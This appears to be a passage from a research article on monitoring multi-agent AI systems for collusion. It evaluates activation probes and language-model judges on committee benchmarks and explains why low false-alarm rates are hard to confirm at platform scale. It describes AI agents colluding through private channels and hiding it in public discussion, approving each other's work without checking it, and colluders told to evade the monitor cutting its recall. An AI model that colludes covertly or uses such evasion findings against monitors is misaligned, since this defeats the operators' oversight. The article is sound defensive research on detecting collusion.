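The tests in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* are closer to a real search. They reuse the 50 committee scenarios from NARCBench, but the number of colluders ranges from one member to all but one, and the monitor is not given their number or identities. The main test has 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 honest discussions.

The monitor gives each agent a suspicion score and combines the scores by one of several rules. At a 1% false alarm rate, the highest single score caught 86% of the attempts. Two scans over all possible groups of colluders caught 85% and 76%. With a larger set of 3,894 honest discussions, the highest single score still caught 70% of the attempts at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

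These figures come from scores taken before the committee votes. After the vote, a detector can detect the outcome instead of the collusion. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. The main test also counts failed attempts. The colluders all voted for their option in only 412 of the 1,000 cases. NARCBench scores its Core runs after the vote.

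Monitors that read only the public discussion did much worse. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best language-model judge caught 25% of the attempts. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so the discussion contained little evidence of collusion. An operator who rents agents from another company usually cannot access their activations and would have to rely on such monitors.

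### Agents that refuse to collude

In earlier tests of activation monitors, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore adds committees in which some members receive the same instruction and decline it. These agents count as honest. Their prompt tells them that they have decided not to take part, and nearly all of them then refuse in the private channel.

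A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's did not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). The study also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. The rebuilt detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 19% of agents that had received no special instruction.

Suppose an invitation to collude reaches 100 of the 1,200 agents on a platform, and five accept. At those rates, the detector would flag about four colluders, 81 refusers and 209 agents that never saw the invitation. About 1.5% of the flagged agents would be colluders.

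The probe that caught 86% of the attempts was trained with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence about their decision to decline, which the probe could have used to tell the two groups apart. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With other models and another task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the fall may be because the probe was never trained on conversations with the instructions removed.

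The same probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which the instructed agents neither agreed to a plan in private nor voted for the target. An automatic check, which nobody verified by hand, put about 154 of the 1,000 attempts in this category. So about 90 of the roughly 860 alarms counted as correct were for agents that received the instruction but apparently did nothing. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring a harmful action, so under their definition those alarms would be false.

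An alarm that detects instructions can still be useful, for example when an outsider has slipped an instruction into an agent's input. It is less useful against collusion that nobody ordered. In one of Rose and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it properly. Their five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73 in this experiment, on 229 rounds with collusion and 251 honest ones. The researchers also imitated the Hugging Face message board in 1,152 runs, but only four agents posted a solution for the others, which is far too few to measure how often a detector would catch this.

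### The cost of a known coalition

COLOSSEUM, the audit by Nakamura and colleagues, gives agents a shared task, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients. It measures regret, the shortfall that a coalition's choices cause, regardless of what the agents were told. In the main experiments, the researchers test whether two agents with a secret channel use it against the group without being prompted to. They ran this test on 19 language models.

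Since the shared objective is a sum of small parts, a computer can hold everyone else's choices fixed and calculate a coalition's regret without running the agents again. It could quickly do this for all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents. But anyone running such a search would also need to know how much regret honest pairs show, because language models' choices vary from run to run.

Suppose a normal run is worth 100 points, and an honest pair's regret averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A regret of 20 points is strong evidence against a pair that shared a secret channel, since an honest pair would reach it about once in 32,000 cases. But in a search of all pairs, about 23 honest pairs would reach it by chance, and the threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate would be about 26 points. These figures assume a bell curve, which may underestimate how often a poorly coordinated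 but honest pair causes a large loss.

### Assigned committees and all possible groups

The false alarm rates for committees apply to groups that already exist. If an operator divides 1,200 agents into 240 committees of five and checks each once at a 1% rate, the expected number of false alarms is

240 × 0.01 = 2.4

and the chance of at least one is about 91%, if the committees are independent. Testing every possible group of five at the same rate would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ false alarms.

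The 1% rate accounts for the search inside each committee. A committee of five has 30 possible sets of colluders, from a single member up to four. The scan picks the highest-scoring set and compares it with a threshold, which the researchers set using honest committees that had gone through the same scan. The rate doesn't cover groups with members from different committees. The 240 committees contain 2,400 pairs of agents, or one in 300 of all the pairs on the platform, so two colluders placed at random would almost never sit on the same committee. A probe that scores agents individually might still flag them separately, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that lone colluders were the hardest to catch.

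A search of the whole platform can avoid producing 2 × 10¹¹ false alarms by using the rule that flags the highest single score, which needs only 1,200 scores. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% for the whole population, instead of for each committee, requires a false-alarm rate per committee of about 0.004%, which is 240 times lower. In the study, recall fell from 86% to 70% when the false-alarm rate was made ten times lower. Nobody knows how much recall would remain at 0.004%, because the 3,894 honest discussions would produce only 0.16 false alarms on average at that rate.

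Changing the task can increase false alarms even for assigned committees. In the study, it raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.5% or 4.0%. At those rates, a pass over 240 committees would produce an expected 6 or 9.6 false alarms, up from 2.4.

### The rule of three

How many honest groups does it take to show that a false alarm rate is low? If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n independent honest groups is

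(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a detector flags each honest group with a small probability p, the chance that it raises no false alarms in n independent honest groups is about e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3, so a detector that raises no false alarms in n honest groups has a false-alarm rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million honest groups if there are no false alarms, and about 4.7 million if there is one.

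The next table applies the rule to the studies. Its last column gives the highest false-alarm rate consistent with observing no false alarms.

| Test | Agents | Honest cases | One false alarm equals | Upper limit with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, blackjack | 4 | 20 | 5% | 14% |
| Rose and colleagues, Transfer | 4 | 36 | 2.8% | 8% |
| Rose and colleagues, Core | 4 | 50 | 2% | 6% |
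| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, main test | 3–8 | 1,900 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, larger test | 3–8 | 3,894 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Even the largest test is too small for the 240 committees. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of 0.05 / 240, or one in 4,800, per committee, and confirming that rate takes about 14,400 honest discussions. The experiments in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* used about 606 hours of graphics-card time to produce roughly 9,000 discussions. At that pace, three million discussions would take the study's two cards more than a decade.

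The rule also assumes that the honest cases are independent. The 1,900 discussions come from only 50 scenarios, about 38 each, and a scenario that confuses the probe once may confuse it repeatedly. If false alarms within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,900 discussions are worth about

1,900 / (1 + 37 × 0.1) ≈ 400

independent ones. A measured rate of 1% could then be anything from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Running the same scenarios more often would narrow this range only slightly, so a better test needs more scenarios.

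### Why AUROC hides the problem

An AUROC measures how well a score ranks collusion above honest behaviour. It does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold, how many groups the monitor searches, or how rare collusion is. A detector for four agents and one for 30,000 can therefore have the same AUROC but produce very different numbers of false alarms.

The table converts AUROC into recall by assuming that the scores of honest and colluding agents follow bell curves with the same spread. The false-alarm rate of one in 14 million is the Bonferroni rate for testing every pair among 1,200 agents.

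| AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at one in 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 5% | 0.007% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 14% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 18% |

The second column is close to the studies' results on Transfer, where Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 38%, and the reproduction's best methods had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 and caught 17% to 23%. The last column extrapolates far beyond any data. It shows that the difference between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.999 hardly matters for one named group but determines whether a search of all pairs is worth running.

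Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch different shares of collusion attempts. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the rules that caught 86% and 76% of the attempts both had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC also doesn't show whether a detector's threshold is set correctly. In another experiment in the study, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe separated those agents from the controls with an AUROC above 0.99, but at the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it flagged 21% of the runs in one control group and 28% in the other.

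A threshold can also be too high. When the researchers told all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, recall at the old threshold fell from 87% to 55%, and false alarms almost disappeared. Most of the loss came from a drop in all the scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

### What an evaluation should report

To calculate how many false alarms a detector would raise on a particular platform, an operator first needs to know the number of candidate groups in the test, how the researchers chose them, and whether the detector was given the number of colluders. The operator also needs to know whether the false alarm rate is per committee, per pair or per search, because a results table can list any of these as "1%".

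Evaluators should then use the rate to calculate how many false alarms a whole population would produce over a stated period. If each of the 240 committees holds one discussion an hour, a 1% rate per discussion produces about 58 false alarms a day, which is more than a team that reads 50 cases a week can handle.

An evaluation should list a separate false alarm rate for each kind of innocent group that resembles a colluding one, including teams with a shared task and agents that run on the same model, because these rates can differ widely from the average over all honest groups. At the 1% threshold in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the probe flagged about 5% of the 300 honest committees with members who had refused an invitation to collude, and about 0.25% of the other 1,600. The committees with refusers therefore accounted for about 15 of the 19 false alarms. At these rates, a search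 of 240 honest committees would produce an average of about 0.6 false alarms if nobody had received an invitation, and 12 if every committee had members who received one and refused.

Every rate needs an uncertainty interval that accounts for repeated scenarios, and the threshold should be set on records outside the test. An evaluation should also state whether it scored which agents the detector named. In the committee tests, the average overlap between the suspects and the real colluders was 1.00, a perfect match, for one scan and 0.92 for the other. These results mostly reflect which agents had received the instruction. Average overlap also doesn't measure false alarms, in which every named agent is innocent, so a population-wide test should count the honest agents the detector accuses.

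Here is how such a report could look for the highest-single-score monitor, with the figures for 1,200 agents computed from the published rates.

| Item | Committee monitor at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|
| Groups searched | One assigned committee of three to eight agents |
| Knowledge of the colluders | Neither number nor names |
| Recall before the vote | 86% (interval 82% to 89%) |
| False alarms among 240 committees | 2.4 per pass, 58 a day with hourly discussions |
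| Rate for committees with refusers | About 5% |
| Rate for other honest committees | About 0.25% |
| Interval for the overall rate | 0.6% to 1.6%, wider if scenarios matter |
| Rate on a new task | 2.5% or 4.0% before recalibration |
| Groups across committees | Not tested |

The study's checklist for testing collusion monitors includes refusers, scores taken before the outcome, and recall at 1% and 0.1% with intervals, but not the number of groups searched or false alarms per population.
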